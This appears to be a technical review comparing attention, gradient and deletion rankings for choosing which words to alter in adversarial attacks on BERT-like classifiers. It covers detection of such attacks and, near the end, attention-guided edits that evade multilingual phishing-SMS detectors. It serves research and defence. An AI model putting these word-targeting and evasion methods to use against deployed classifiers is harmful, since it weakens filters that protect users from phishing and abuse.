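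| Random dropout of neurons | 56% | 47% | 59% |
| Most-attended tokens masked | 38% | 33% | 33% |
| Original attention restored | 13% | 9% | 13% |

About half of the attacks fail against a second model trained on the same data, even with its attention unmodified. Masking the most-attended 10–20% of tokens in each layer stops more of them, and restoring the original attention stops nearly all, so the changes to attention seem to matter. But masking is a weak defence against an attacker who can adapt. When TextFooler could query the masked model directly, it succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 48% against the unprotected model.

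Restoring the original attention also gives the model information about the original text. In *The Topological BERT*, Perez and Reinauer (2022) trained a classifier whose only input is BERT's attention maps. It treats each map as a network of tokens, adds the links from strongest to weakest, and records when tokens become connected. On a grammar task it reached 81.2% accuracy, versus 80.6% for the BERT model that produced the maps. If attention maps alone can classify a text, restoring the original maps supplies evidence for the original label, whether or not attention caused the mistake. It would be useful to also run the original words with the altered text's attention and see whether the prediction flips.

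Shen and colleagues' second piece of evidence is weaker. They joined the five most-attended tokens from each of the last six layers into an artificial sentence and measured a classifier's confidence on it. On Amazon reviews, the confidence differed by 0.37 on average between altered and original texts, compared with 0.19 when they randomly masked 10% of the original. They infer that attention moved to irrelevant tokens, but the attacks had replaced the relevant words. In one of their examples, "Great" becomes "Grande", which is among the most-attended tokens in layer 22. Even if attention had stayed at the same positions, the artificial sentence would have lost "Great", which could have changed the confidence.

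Perez and Reinauer tested their classifier, which uses BERT's attention maps, on 89 successful attacks on BERT using movie reviews. The classifier had labeled 83 of the original reviews correctly, and it kept its answer for 40 of those (48%) after the attack. In these 40 cases, it could still recover the original label from the attention maps even though BERT's output was wrong. This may not mean the maps are stable, because the attacks targeted BERT's output and not the classifier. Shen and colleagues found a roughly similar survival rate when they tried altered texts on a different model.

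The attention maps themselves did change, but Perez and Reinauer found that the size of the change in a single head could vary by a factor of 100 between attacks. An average change may therefore not be meaningful. They measured the change on their network summaries because a replacement often changes the number of tokens, and there is no standard way to compare attention maps of different sizes.

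### Detecting an altered text from inside the model

Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, looked for signs of an attack by examining which attention heads the model needs for each text, instead of where those heads attend. They attached an adjustable gate to every head's output and, without changing the model, tuned the gates for each text to favour the model's own prediction. They kept the heads whose gates opened fastest, usually 20 to 40 of BERT-base's 144.

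The resulting gate pattern mostly reflects the predicted label. Altered texts cluster with ordinary texts of the class that BERT wrongly assigns to them, and within each cluster, altered and ordinary texts are only moderately distinct. When an attack on a positive review succeeds, BERT therefore uses roughly the same heads as it would for a negative one. This differs from a shift in attention weights because a gate scales a head's whole output, including the values.

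Biju and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the output of each layer, then switched the selected heads off and the unselected heads on in the middle layers. More than two of these classifiers disagreed with BERT's original prediction for 52.5% of altered texts, compared with 23.1% of ordinary texts. The gap was largest in the last few layers. Because the network was deliberately disrupted, these results are better evidence of how fragile the prediction is than of how a change spreads through BERT in normal use.

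Biju and colleagues detected altered texts with 73% to 92% accuracy across ten datasets by combining the gates with the other signals. The gates alone reached 66% to 83%. Their attacks included character edits and deletions as well as word replacements, so these figures don't show how well the method would detect a single replaced word.

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measured fragility more directly. They masked up to 20 words in a text, one at a time, and computed the cosine distance between the text's final embedding before and after each masking. They used RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later relatives of BERT, with three datasets and three attacks. On average, masking shifted the embeddings of altered texts about 1.9 times as much as those of ordinary texts. Both shifts were small, at about 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for ordinary ones, or rotations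 of roughly 14 and 10 degrees.

The ratio was 1.88 even when Tuck and Verma chose the words at random, so the extra sensitivity doesn't seem to be confined to the replaced words. This is partly unavoidable in short texts, since 20 words chosen at random from 40 will include about half of any other 20. Tuck and Verma attribute the sensitivity to altered texts lying close to the boundary between two labels. If that is right, some of it may come from being near the boundary rather than from the attack, and ordinary texts equally near the boundary would be a fairer comparison.

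## Attention compared with gradients and word deletion

In the 2019 test, greedy selection found vulnerable words far more often than ASMAX did, but it needs many more runs of the model. Attention could still be useful to an attacker if it ranked words nearly as well with less computation. The closest alternative to attention is the gradient, which takes only slightly more computation and usually needs the same access to the model.

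### Three ways to score a word

For TextFooler's deletion score, let $F_Y(X)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w}$ be the text without the word $w$. Jin and colleagues define the score as

$$I_w = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}) & \text{if the label stays } Y \\ \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\big) + \big(F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big) & \text{if it changes to } \bar Y \end{cases}$$

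Suppose BERT gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If deleting "nice" lowers that probability to 0.60, "nice" scores 0.30. If deleting "loved" lowers the probability to 0.30, the label flips, and "loved" scores 1.20, which is the 0.60 drop in the positive probability plus the 0.60 rise in the negative one. Adding the rise can change the ranking only when there are more than two labels, because with two, a deletion that flips the label always lowers the original label's probability more than one that doesn't. TextFooler then drops words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking to protect the grammar.

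BERT-ATTACK, which masks the word instead, compares the model's raw score $o_Y$ for the correct label, before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The masking score of Li and colleagues is

$$I_w = o_Y(X) - o_Y(X_{w \to \text{mask}})$$

The masking score ignores the other labels. If masking a word leaves the correct label's score at 6 but raises another label's score from 0 to 7, the prediction flips, yet the word gets a masking score of zero.

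The gradient score needs no edit at all. With $L$ for the loss and $e_j$ for the embedding of fragment $j$, Tuck and Verma add up the score over a word's fragments:

$$G_w = \sum_{j \in w} \|\nabla_{e_j} L\|_2$$

Deletion and masking measure how a real edit affects the whole model, but they only remove a word and don't measure what a replacement might add. The gradient estimates the effect of small movements of the embedding in every direction, including towards possible replacements, but swapping a whole word is not a small movement.

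### What each ranking costs

Deleting or masking each word of a 157-word review in turn takes 157 extra forward passes. Attention needs only one forward pass, while the gradient also needs a backward pass, which typically takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

That is very little in an attack that runs the model hundreds of times. The table shows the average number of queries Li and colleagues report for attacks on BERT, and the share used to rank the words, assuming the totals include the ranking.

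| Texts | Average words | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 43 | 357 (12%) | 213 (20%) |
| Yelp | 157 | 743 (21%) | 273 (58%) |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 1,134 (19%) | 454 (47%) |

A gradient or attention ranking would therefore save TextFooler at most a fifth of its queries, but could halve the number BERT-ATTACK needs on longer texts. The saving disappears if that ranking is worse than the deletion ranking, because the attacker then wastes queries on substitutes for the wrong words. Jin and colleagues consider word selection trivial for an attacker who can inspect the gradients, and use deletion because their attack is black-box.

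In practice, Tuck and Verma also found little difference in running time between gradients and attention rollout, typically no more than 0.005 seconds per text. The running times include masking the 20 top-ranked words one by one, which takes equally long with either ranking.

### Where attention enters the gradient

The earlier formula for a small change shows how the gradient score relates to attention. Suppose a classifier reads only $z_i$, the output of a single head at position $i$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_i$. If an attacker moves the vector at another position $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the loss changes by

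$$\delta L = a_{ij}\,\big[\,g \cdot W_V\varepsilon \;+\; g \cdot (v_j - z_i)\,\lambda\,\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the change in the scaled logit. For a given $\varepsilon$, only $a_{ij}$ and $v_j$ differ from word to word. If the value path were all that mattered, the gradient scores would be proportional to the attention weights and the two rankings would be identical. The logit path adds a correction that depends on how far a word's value lies from the average in a direction that matters to the label.

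Averaging attention weights counts BERT's 144 heads equally, whereas the gradient weights each head by its effect on the label. Suppose head A has no effect on the label and gives 0.60 to "the" and 0.10 to "awful", while head B determines the label and gives 0.10 to "the" and 0.40 to "awful". The average ranks "the" above "awful", 0.35 to 0.25. On the value path, head A contributes nothing to the gradient, so "awful" scores four times as high as "the".

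So attention should agree best with the gradient in a model with one set of attention weights right before the classifier. This is consistent with ASMAX's much better results against the LSTM in 2019.

### Erasing the most-attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention on models of this simpler kind. They trained 24 non-BERT classifiers, six designs on each of four datasets, to predict review ratings or question topics. The last attention layer gives one weight to each sentence in half of the models and to each word in the other half. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the label changed.

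The table shows how often this happened in the models that attend to sentences and use a recurrent network to process the text first.

| Texts | Average sentences | Top-attention sentence erased | Random other sentence erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Attention carries information here, since erasing the top sentence was two to five times as likely to flip the label as erasing another one. But erasing the top sentence left the label unchanged in at least 85% of texts. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence for a label is often spread over several sentences, any one of which would be enough. They also compared how far each erasure moved the output probabilities. Even when the top item's attention weight was 0.4 higher than the random item's, the two erasures often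 had nearly the same effect.

They then erased items in ranked order, highest first, until the label changed. A better ranking should need fewer erasures. They ranked items by attention, at random, and by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight, which differs from the gradient with respect to a word's embedding. In 10 of the 16 models that process the text before attending to it, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

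The formula for one changed word suggests why. Erasing an item with weight $a$ and value $v$ moves the layer's output by $-a(v - r)$, where $r$ is the weighted average of the other values. The effect on the decision is therefore roughly

$$-a\,(v - r)\cdot g$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of the decision with respect to the layer's output. Attention supplies only $a$. The gradient with respect to the weight supplies only $v \cdot g$, and the product of the two supplies both. The product often needed slightly fewer erasures than the gradient alone. For an attacker who can change only one word, the top of the ranking matters most, and there this gradient was less impressive: its first item flipped fewer labels than attention's in 14 of the 24 models.

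Under every ranking, surprisingly many items often had to be erased before the label changed. In several cases, at least half of the texts kept their label until nearly every item was gone. This effect was strongest in models that attend to individual words after a recurrent network has processed them. The label changed much sooner in models that mixed each word only with its close neighbours. It changed sooner still in models with no mixing, where ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent network spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many positions, so the weight on a position no longer corresponds neatly to a weight on a word.

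BERT's attention weights have two disadvantages. The first-layer weights are far from the classifier, and the last-layer weights apply to vectors that already mix information from several words. This comparison is only suggestive, because BERT's attention works differently. Serrano and Smith list multi-head attention, self-attention and lower layers as untested.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

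These experiments are part of a wider debate about whether attention explains a model's decisions. Serrano and Smith report that another 2019 study, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation*, found attention to be a highly inconsistent predictor of how much each input matters to the full model. Jain and Wallace also used recurrent networks.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that such a claim depends on the definition of explanation, and that a test has to take every part of the model into account.

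The argument about definitions doesn't matter much to an attacker. A ranking is useful if replacing its top words changes the label, whether or not it explains the original prediction. The other objection is more relevant, because erasing an attention weight only rescales the remaining weights and leaves the vectors and the rest of the model unchanged, while replacing a word changes the vectors, the weights and everything computed from them. A word may therefore be vulnerable even if erasing its weight has no effect, or not be vulnerable even if erasing its weight has a large one.

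### Rankings tested on BERT

Tests that alter words in BERT's input are better evidence. Jin et al. and Li et al. both reran their attacks on BERT, choosing different words to alter. The table shows their results, converted to attack success rates.

| Attack and texts | Highest-scoring words | Random words | Lowest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, movie reviews | 87% | 21% | – |
| TextFooler, AG News | 87% | 14% | – |
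| TextFooler, SNLI (sentence pairs) | 96% | 34% | – |
| BERT-ATTACK, MultiNLI | 91% | 76% | 68% |

The gap for TextFooler is very large. Yet when Yoo and colleagues compared deletion ranking with a random order on Yelp, using words with similar embeddings as replacements, the results were close, at 34% against 30%. The number of words the attacker may change probably explains much of this. Jin and colleagues kept the share of altered words the same in both runs, so the random attack couldn't make up for poor choices by changing more words. If they held the random attack to the average share on every text, the comparison also favours the ranked attack, which could exceed that average on difficult texts. Still, their comparison is closer to ASMAX and ASMIN, which can change only one word.

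BERT-ATTACK can change more words to compensate for a poor ranking. Li and colleagues report that the attack altered 8.8% of words when it started with the highest masking scores, 12.2% in random order and 15.0% when it started with the lowest. Even with more words changed, the success rate was lower in random order and lowest when the attack started with the lowest scores.

If a ranking identifies vulnerable words, attacks on its top, random and bottom words should succeed at clearly different rates. On MultiNLI, the success rates for the top and bottom words by masking score differ by 23 points, even though the attack can partly compensate for bad choices. ASMAX and ASMIN, which can't compensate, differ by 1 point. The two studies used different replacements and samples, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the attention ranking shows hardly any separation.

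### One typo in a high-gradient word

*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) tests gradients with the control that the 2019 attention experiment lacked. It compares keyboard typos in the words with the highest gradient scores, the words with the lowest, and random words. The typos include extra, missing and swapped letters, neighbouring keys, and common misspellings. At each step, the attack picks a word, tries its possible typos, and recomputes the gradients before picking again. The random version presumably searches for typos in the same way.

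The target was BERT-base on 872 sentences from movie reviews, where its accuracy before the attack was 92.9%.

| Typos allowed | Highest gradient | Random word | Lowest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 56.8% | 85.7% |
| 7 | 53.0% | 51.6% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

A single typo changed about 26% of BERT's correct predictions when it was in the highest-gradient word, 7% when it was in a random word, and 1% when it was in the lowest-gradient word. Another table in the paper gives an accuracy of 70.3% instead of 69.0% for the highest-gradient word, which would lower the 26% to about 24%. Either way, the difference between the highest-gradient word and a random word is many times larger than chance would produce with 872 sentences.

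The results for the lowest-gradient words give little support to the idea behind ASMIN, that an unimportant word can be vulnerable if its replacement attracts attention. But a low gradient is not the same as low attention, and an attacker restricted to typos has far fewer replacements to choose from than one who can use any word in the vocabulary. Low-gradient words were also often short and common, such as "the" and "it", so they had fewer letters to mistype.

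With seven or more typos, choosing words at random did more damage than choosing high-gradient words. Sun and colleagues explain that the highest-gradient words already contain typos by then, so the attack keeps altering them instead of new words. They recommend mixing high-gradient and random choices. The flaw is in the search, not in using gradients to choose the first word, and an attacker could avoid it by skipping words that already have a typo.

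The separation is smaller on SQuAD, a dataset in which BERT answers questions about a passage. One typo in the question reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 23.6% when it was in the highest-gradient word, 35.6% when it was in a random word and 41.8% when it was in the lowest-gradient word. The order is the same, but a typo in almost any word greatly reduces accuracy. Word selection matters less when a task is this fragile, which may also partly explain why ASMAX and ASMIN both did well on MultiNLI.

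A typo can act like a much larger edit because BERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments. Changing "inspire" to "inspird" produces "ins", "pi" and "rd", whose embeddings have little to do with that of the original word. Human readers are less affected. Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos in 100 sentences. With up to five typos per sentence, they noticed something wrong in an average of 18.8 sentences when the typos were in high-gradient words and 41.3 when they were in low-gradient words. The comparison is slightly unfair because the high-gradient attack often changes the same word more than once. With one typo, the averages were much closer, at 15.9 and 19.8.

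### Finding the words that an attack changed

Tuck and Verma compared gradients and attention on RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They took texts that had already fooled the model and ranked the words four ways: by gradient score, by attention rollout, by Grad-SAM, and at random. Grad-SAM multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and averages the products over heads and layers. A good ranking should put the altered words near the top.

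They measured this with NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for altered words that rank higher. In its usual form, cut off after the top 20 words, it is

$$\text{NDCG@20} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{r=1}^{20} \frac{c_r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

where $c_r$ is 1 if the attack altered the word at rank $r$ and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the highest value that the sum could reach for that text. Suppose an attack altered two words. If a ranking puts them first and fourth, the sum is 1 + 0.43 and $Z$ is 1 + 0.63, so the NDCG is 0.88. If it puts them fifth and twelfth, the NDCG is 0.40.

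The gradient score was best at ranking the altered words across all three datasets and both models. On AG News with RoBERTa and TextFooler, its NDCG@20 was above 0.7. Rollout did notably worse against TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, which replace whole words. Tuck and Verma also tried integrated gradients, which average the gradient over many points between a blank input and the real text. On the same task, this method scored 0.640 with 10 points and 0.645 with 100, so the extra computation barely helped.

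Recall, the share of altered words that appear in the top 20, shows a similar gap. On Yelp with RoBERTa, gradient recall was above 80% when the attack had altered one to six words. Attention recall fell sharply above six altered words and was below 40% for the most heavily altered texts. Text length may explain part of that decline. The expected recall of a random ranking is 20 divided by the number of words in the text, regardless of how many were altered, and it fell in a similar way. The heavily altered texts must therefore have been longer, which makes high recall harder for any ranking.

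Tuck and Verma used the rankings to choose which words to mask in their detector, so the detector's accuracy is another test of the rankings. The table shows their results averaged over datasets and models.

| Ranking | TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 83% |
| Attention rollout | 76% | 85% |
| Grad-SAM | 82% | 89% |
| Gradient score | 86% | 93% |

For word-replacement attacks, rollout is barely better than choosing words at random. Even that small advantage may not come from choosing better words, because the detector also receives the importance scores as input, and random selection gives it no useful scores.

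### Exceptions for misspelled words

Attention did relatively better against DeepWordBug, which misspells words instead of replacing them. Attention's NDCG sometimes approached that of the gradient methods, especially on shorter texts. In one case, DeBERTa on AG News, the detector was slightly more accurate with rollout than with the gradient score (90.2% versus 89.7%).

The scoring method may help explain this. Tuck and Verma add up the scores of a word's fragments, and a misspelled word usually splits into more fragments. If every token received the same attention, a misspelled word with three fragments would still score three times as high as an ordinary word with one. High scores could therefore identify misspellings without reflecting the word's importance to the prediction.

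Finding the altered words also mattered less for detecting DeepWordBug. The rank correlation between NDCG and detection accuracy was 0.66 for BERT-ATTACK and 0.52 for TextFooler, but −0.10 for DeepWordBug, which is not statistically different from zero. On IMDB, whose texts are long, the correlation across all three attacks was also weak, at 0.26.

### Why the comparison is indirect

Tuck and Verma ranked words after the attack, but an attacker needs to rank them before changing the text. Once a word has been replaced, the gradient at its position may be large because of the replacement rather than because the original word was vulnerable.

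Their measure of success, NDCG, also gives higher scores to rankings that resemble the attack's own. All three attacks edit the words they score as most important, and NDCG counts those words as correct and all others as wrong. If an attack flipped the label by replacing "awful", a ranking gets no credit for putting "boring" first, even if replacing "boring" would have worked equally well. The results therefore show that gradients agree with deletion and masking more than rollout does, but not that gradients are better at finding vulnerable words.

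Rollout is also only one way to turn attention into scores. Tuck and Verma add up the columns of the rollout matrix instead of using only the row that leads to the classifier. Their printed formula multiplies the layers in the opposite order from Abnar and Zuidema's, which would distort the scores if Tuck and Verma's code does the same. They didn't test raw first-layer attention, which ASMAX uses. In Abnar and Zuidema's grammar task, raw first-layer attention agreed with deletion almost as well as rollout did.

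A direct test would use each ranking to choose a word in the same unaltered texts, then search equally hard for a replacement. Sun and colleagues did this with gradients and random choice, and Hsieh and colleagues came close to doing it with attention and greedy selection, but neither study compared attention with gradients.

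## Later attacks that choose words by attention

An attacker with only black-box access can't read BERT's attention weights, and greedy selection takes one query per word. Most black-box attacks use greedy selection anyway. *VertAttack* (2024), for example, evades classifiers by writing words vertically, and finds the best word by removing each one in turn, a method it credits partly to Hsieh and colleagues. A few attacks instead use attention, either from a second model that the attacker trains or from the model under attack.

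### Attention from a second model

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, attacked BERT and an LSTM using attention scores from separate models. For reviews, the scores came from a hierarchical attention network, a recurrent model that weights the words in each sentence and then the sentences in the text. For sentence pairs, they came from a small model that matches the words of one sentence with those of the other. Since a black-box attacker wouldn't have the target's training data, the researchers trained these models on different datasets. For instance, they attacked a classifier of IMDB film reviews using attention from a model trained on Yelp.

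They multiply each word's attention score $\alpha_i$ by a second score, $P_i$, which estimates how far the most damaging synonym would lower the target's confidence:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha_i \, P_i$$

$P_i$ measures the effect of real replacements, which attention scores from the original text can't reveal. But testing every synonym of every word would take far too many queries, so Maheshwary and colleagues use locality-sensitive hashing, a way of grouping similar vectors:

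1. Replace the word with each of its synonyms in turn, and discard the versions that break the attack's rules.
2. Convert each remaining version of the text to a vector with a sentence encoder, and reduce the vector to five bits. Each bit records whether the vector points towards or away from a random direction.
3. Put the versions with the same five bits in one group, and query the target with one random version from each group. The largest drop in confidence is $P_i$.

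Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ get the same bit with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$. If the angle is 10 degrees, all five bits match about 75% of the time. Very similar versions therefore tend to share a group, and a word with 40 synonyms may need only a few queries. The attack repeats the hashing 15 times with new random directions and keeps the round that produces the fewest groups.

Maheshwary and colleagues attacked BERT with four word rankings, using the same WordNet synonyms each time, to find out what each part contributes. Each cell gives the success rate, the share of words changed and the average number of queries.

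| Ranking | IMDB | Yelp | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5%, 13.3%, 508 | 87.3%, 15.0%, 306 | 88.8%, 14.3%, 60 |
| Attention only | 94.0%, 9.3%, 851 | 91.0%, 11.0%, 550 | 92.4%, 11.7%, 121 |
| Hashing only | 95.3%, 8.0%, 695 | 90.2%, 10.2%, 475 | 94.3%, 10.1%, 100 |
| Both | 96.4%, 7.5%, 563 | 92.6%, 9.8%, 366 | 95.1%, 9.6%, 66 |

The first two rows provide the random-order control that the 2019 experiment lacked. Ranking by attention raises the success rate by 3.5 to 3.7 percentage points and cuts the number of words changed by 18% to 30%. If each attack used the 1,000 texts of the main experiment, each gain in success rate is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

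High-attention words can therefore be better targets than random ones, even in attacks on BERT. But the attention scores come from much simpler models. In the model used for reviews, attention is applied close to the classifier, as in the LSTM that ASMAX attacked effectively. Such a model may well give high weights to words like "awful", which matter to almost any sentiment classifier. The result doesn't show that BERT's own attention would give these words high weights.

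Attention adds less once the attack already uses $P_i$. Maheshwary and colleagues write that removing attention lowers the success rate by 2% on average and raises the number of queries by 20%. In their table, the success rate falls less, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, and the number of queries rises more, by 23% to 51%. None of the three drops in success rate reaches two standard errors.

The query counts are also hard to reconcile with the method as described. The hashing step covers every word whether or not the score includes attention, so attention can save queries only later, when the attack replaces words. On MultiNLI, where texts average 10 words, adding attention lowers the share of words changed from 10.1% to 9.6%, or about a twentieth of a word per text, yet the reported saving is 34 queries. The attention-only attack also uses far more queries than the random attack, even though it needs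 none to rank the words and changes fewer of them. The code may hash only the most-attended words, or the attention-only attack may test every synonym, but Maheshwary and colleagues mention neither. The success rates and the share of words changed are more reliable evidence than the query counts.

The reported 75% saving in queries is an average over four earlier attacks, two of which run very long searches. One of those two used 81,351 queries per IMDB review against BERT, compared with 737 for the new attack. The new attack uses 12% to 39% fewer queries than TextFooler.

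In *AED*, Liu, Huang and Cai (2021) also took attention from a second model, but they trained it to imitate the target. This model, a two-layer LSTM with one attention layer, learns from the target's predicted labels and ranks the words. The attack then replaces the highest-ranked words one at a time, searching groups of similar words for the substitute that raises the target's loss most.

The targets were a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (GRU). The table shows their accuracy before the attack and after 15 rounds of replacement.

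| Texts and target | Before | Random words | Attention-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, GRU | 89.6% | 88.8% | 69.9% |
| IMDB, CNN | 87.0% | 84.7% | 61.7% |
| Amazon, GRU | 96.0% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Amazon, CNN | 93.5% | 81.3% | 73.2% |

The attention-based attack does more damage in every row, but Liu and colleagues describe the baseline only as word substitution with a random selection strategy. If the baseline also chose its substitutes at random, part of the gap comes from the attention-based attack's better search for replacements. The 2019 comparison between ASMAX and RANDOM had the same flaw. Liu and colleagues also tried to include BERT as a target but dropped it because its accuracy hardly improved even after long training.

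### The target's own attention, combined with gradients

With white-box access, an attacker can combine attention with gradients. Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Saliency Attention and Semantic Similarity-Driven Adversarial Perturbation*, call their version SASSP. It averages the target's attention weights over every head in every layer to get an attention score $a_i$, then adds it to the gradient score $s_i$:

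$$c_i = \alpha s_i + \beta a_i$$

The attack targets every word whose $c_i$ is at least a set fraction of the highest $c_i$ in the text. An attention weight belongs to a pair of positions, but the printed formula for $a_i$ has only one index, for the word. So, as in the 2019 experiment, it is unclear whether the score is a column average or the weight from one position such as [CLS]. Averaging all layers also mixes early-layer weights, which apply to individual words, with late-layer weights, which apply to mixtures of words.

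Adding the two scores creates another problem, because gradients depend on how confident the model is. With the usual cross-entropy loss and two labels, the gradient is roughly proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. Gradients are therefore about 100 times smaller for a text with $p = 0.999$ than for one with $p = 0.90$, while the attention weights may be similar. With fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the ranking could depend mostly on gradients when the model is uncertain and mostly on attention when it is confident. Multiplying the scores would avoid this, since shrinking every gradient by the same factor wouldn't change the order. Waghela and colleagues recommend choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by cross-validation but don't report their values.

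The SASSP paper compared SASSP with CLARE on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. CLARE is an earlier attack that uses a language model to suggest replacements. The main target was a distilled version of RoBERTa.

| Texts | CLARE: success | SASSP: success | CLARE: words changed | SASSP: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 79.7% | 82.6% | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| AG News | 79.1% | 83.4% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
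| MultiNLI | 88.1% | 93.6% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| QNLI (questions and possible answers) | 83.8% | 93.2% | 11.8% | 5.8% |

SASSP succeeds more often than the baseline, CLARE, and with fewer changes, but the experiment can't show that attention is the reason. Waghela and colleagues changed the similarity checks as well as the word selection, and they didn't test SASSP with $\beta = 0$, which would have removed only attention. They write that CLARE ranks words by gradient, whereas Maheshwary and colleagues list it among the attacks that rank words much as TextFooler does, by removing or masking them. If Maheshwary and colleagues are right, SASSP's advantage could come entirely from its gradient scores.

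Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, combined attention with gradients by multiplication. Their method gives a score to each link, meaning the attention that one token pays to another. For head $h$ in a layer with attention weights $A$, the attribution scores are

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial A_h}\,dt$$

where $F$ is the model's output and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The integral averages the gradient while the layer's attention weights grow from zero to their actual values, which Hao and colleagues approximate with 20 steps. A single gradient at the actual weights can be close to zero when the model is already confident, even if the link helped to make it confident.

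A link with a high weight can still have a low score. A link with a weight of 0.50 and an average gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a link with a weight of 0.10 and an average gradient of 0.60 scores 0.06. In one example from BERT, the links with [SEP] have fairly high weights but low attribution scores. Attribution was also better than attention for identifying important heads. When Hao and colleagues removed the two heads with the highest attribution from every layer, accuracy fell sharply. Choosing the heads by average attention instead had a weaker effect.

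They used the strongest links to build triggers, short sets of words that an attacker can insert into many texts. They summed each link's attribution over the heads of a layer, took its highest value in any layer, and extracted the top links from 3,000 texts. Each trigger has fewer than five tokens, which are inserted at the same relative positions as in their source text. In one sentence pair that BERT labels a contradiction, the strongest links join "floods" to "ice" and "Iowa" to "Florida". Inserting these four words into other pairs can make BERT label those pairs contradictions too.

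| Texts and true label | Accuracy before | With the strongest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, entailment | 82.9% | 0.8% |
| MultiNLI, neutral | 82.0% | 34.8% |
| MultiNLI, contradiction | 84.9% | 34.2% |
| SST-2, positive | 92.8% | 55.0% |
| SST-2, negative | 91.8% | 72.2% |

The fall to 0.8% is less impressive than it looks because it comes from adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of each pair. If the first sentence doesn't mention math, it may no longer entail the second, so BERT could be right to change its answer. For the movie reviews, Hao and colleagues excluded words with obvious emotional content, but their triggers still include "not" and "nothing", which can reverse a sentence's meaning.

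They also didn't build triggers from the links with the highest raw weights, or from random links, so the results don't show how much attribution helped. The triggers reveal words that BERT relies on too heavily across many texts. They give little information about which word in a given review is vulnerable, because the attack adds words without changing the original ones.

### Last-layer attention and phishing messages

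*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* is the closest later test of ranking words by a transformer's raw attention. The attack targets mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, multilingual models that detect phishing in English and Swahili text messages. It alters the 3, 6 or 10 tokens with the most attention in the last layer, using one of three kinds of edit: misspellings and look-alike characters, changes to spacing and punctuation, or translation into the other language.

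The study measures damage by the relative loss in F1, a score that falls when the model misses phishing messages or flags harmless ones:

$$\text{RDR} = \frac{F1_{\text{clean}} - F1_{\text{adversarial}}}{F1_{\text{clean}}}$$

| Edit | Target | Top 3 tokens | Top 6 tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | mBERT | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.152 |
| Characters | XLM-RoBERTa | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.233 |
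| Spacing | mBERT | 0.050 | 0.186 | 0.322 |
| Spacing | XLM-RoBERTa | 0.002 | 0.096 | 0.351 |
| Translation | mBERT | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| Translation | XLM-RoBERTa | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.048 |

In preliminary tests, untargeted attacks caused a loss below 0.03 at every intensity. The largest loss from an attention-guided attack was 0.351, which took XLM-RoBERTa's F1 from 0.957 to 0.621. With about 71 phishing messages in the test set, these scores mean that the model caught about 66 before the attack and at least 32 after it. At most about half of the messages it had caught therefore got through, and possibly fewer, because part of the loss in F1 could come from harmless messages wrongly flagged.

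The researchers report that attacks guided by attention worked better than untargeted ones, but they give no detailed results for the untargeted attacks. Both kinds of attack used Google's Gemini model to write the altered messages. It isn't clear whether the untargeted attacks altered as many tokens, or as heavily. A proper control would apply the same edits to the same number of random tokens, which the researchers leave to future work. They also didn't test attacks on the least-attended tokens.

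The small test set adds to the uncertainty. Each additional missed message lowers the score by about 0.008, so the difference between 0.03 and the 0.05 that mBERT lost to three spacing edits comes from only two or three messages.

The table as a whole also supports attention less than the worst case does. If attention identified the most vulnerable tokens, altering the top three should do substantial damage, but four of the six losses in the three-token column are below 0.03, no worse than the untargeted attacks. Losses above 0.1 appear only when the attack alters 6 or 10 tokens, and 10 tokens could be a quarter or more of a text message.

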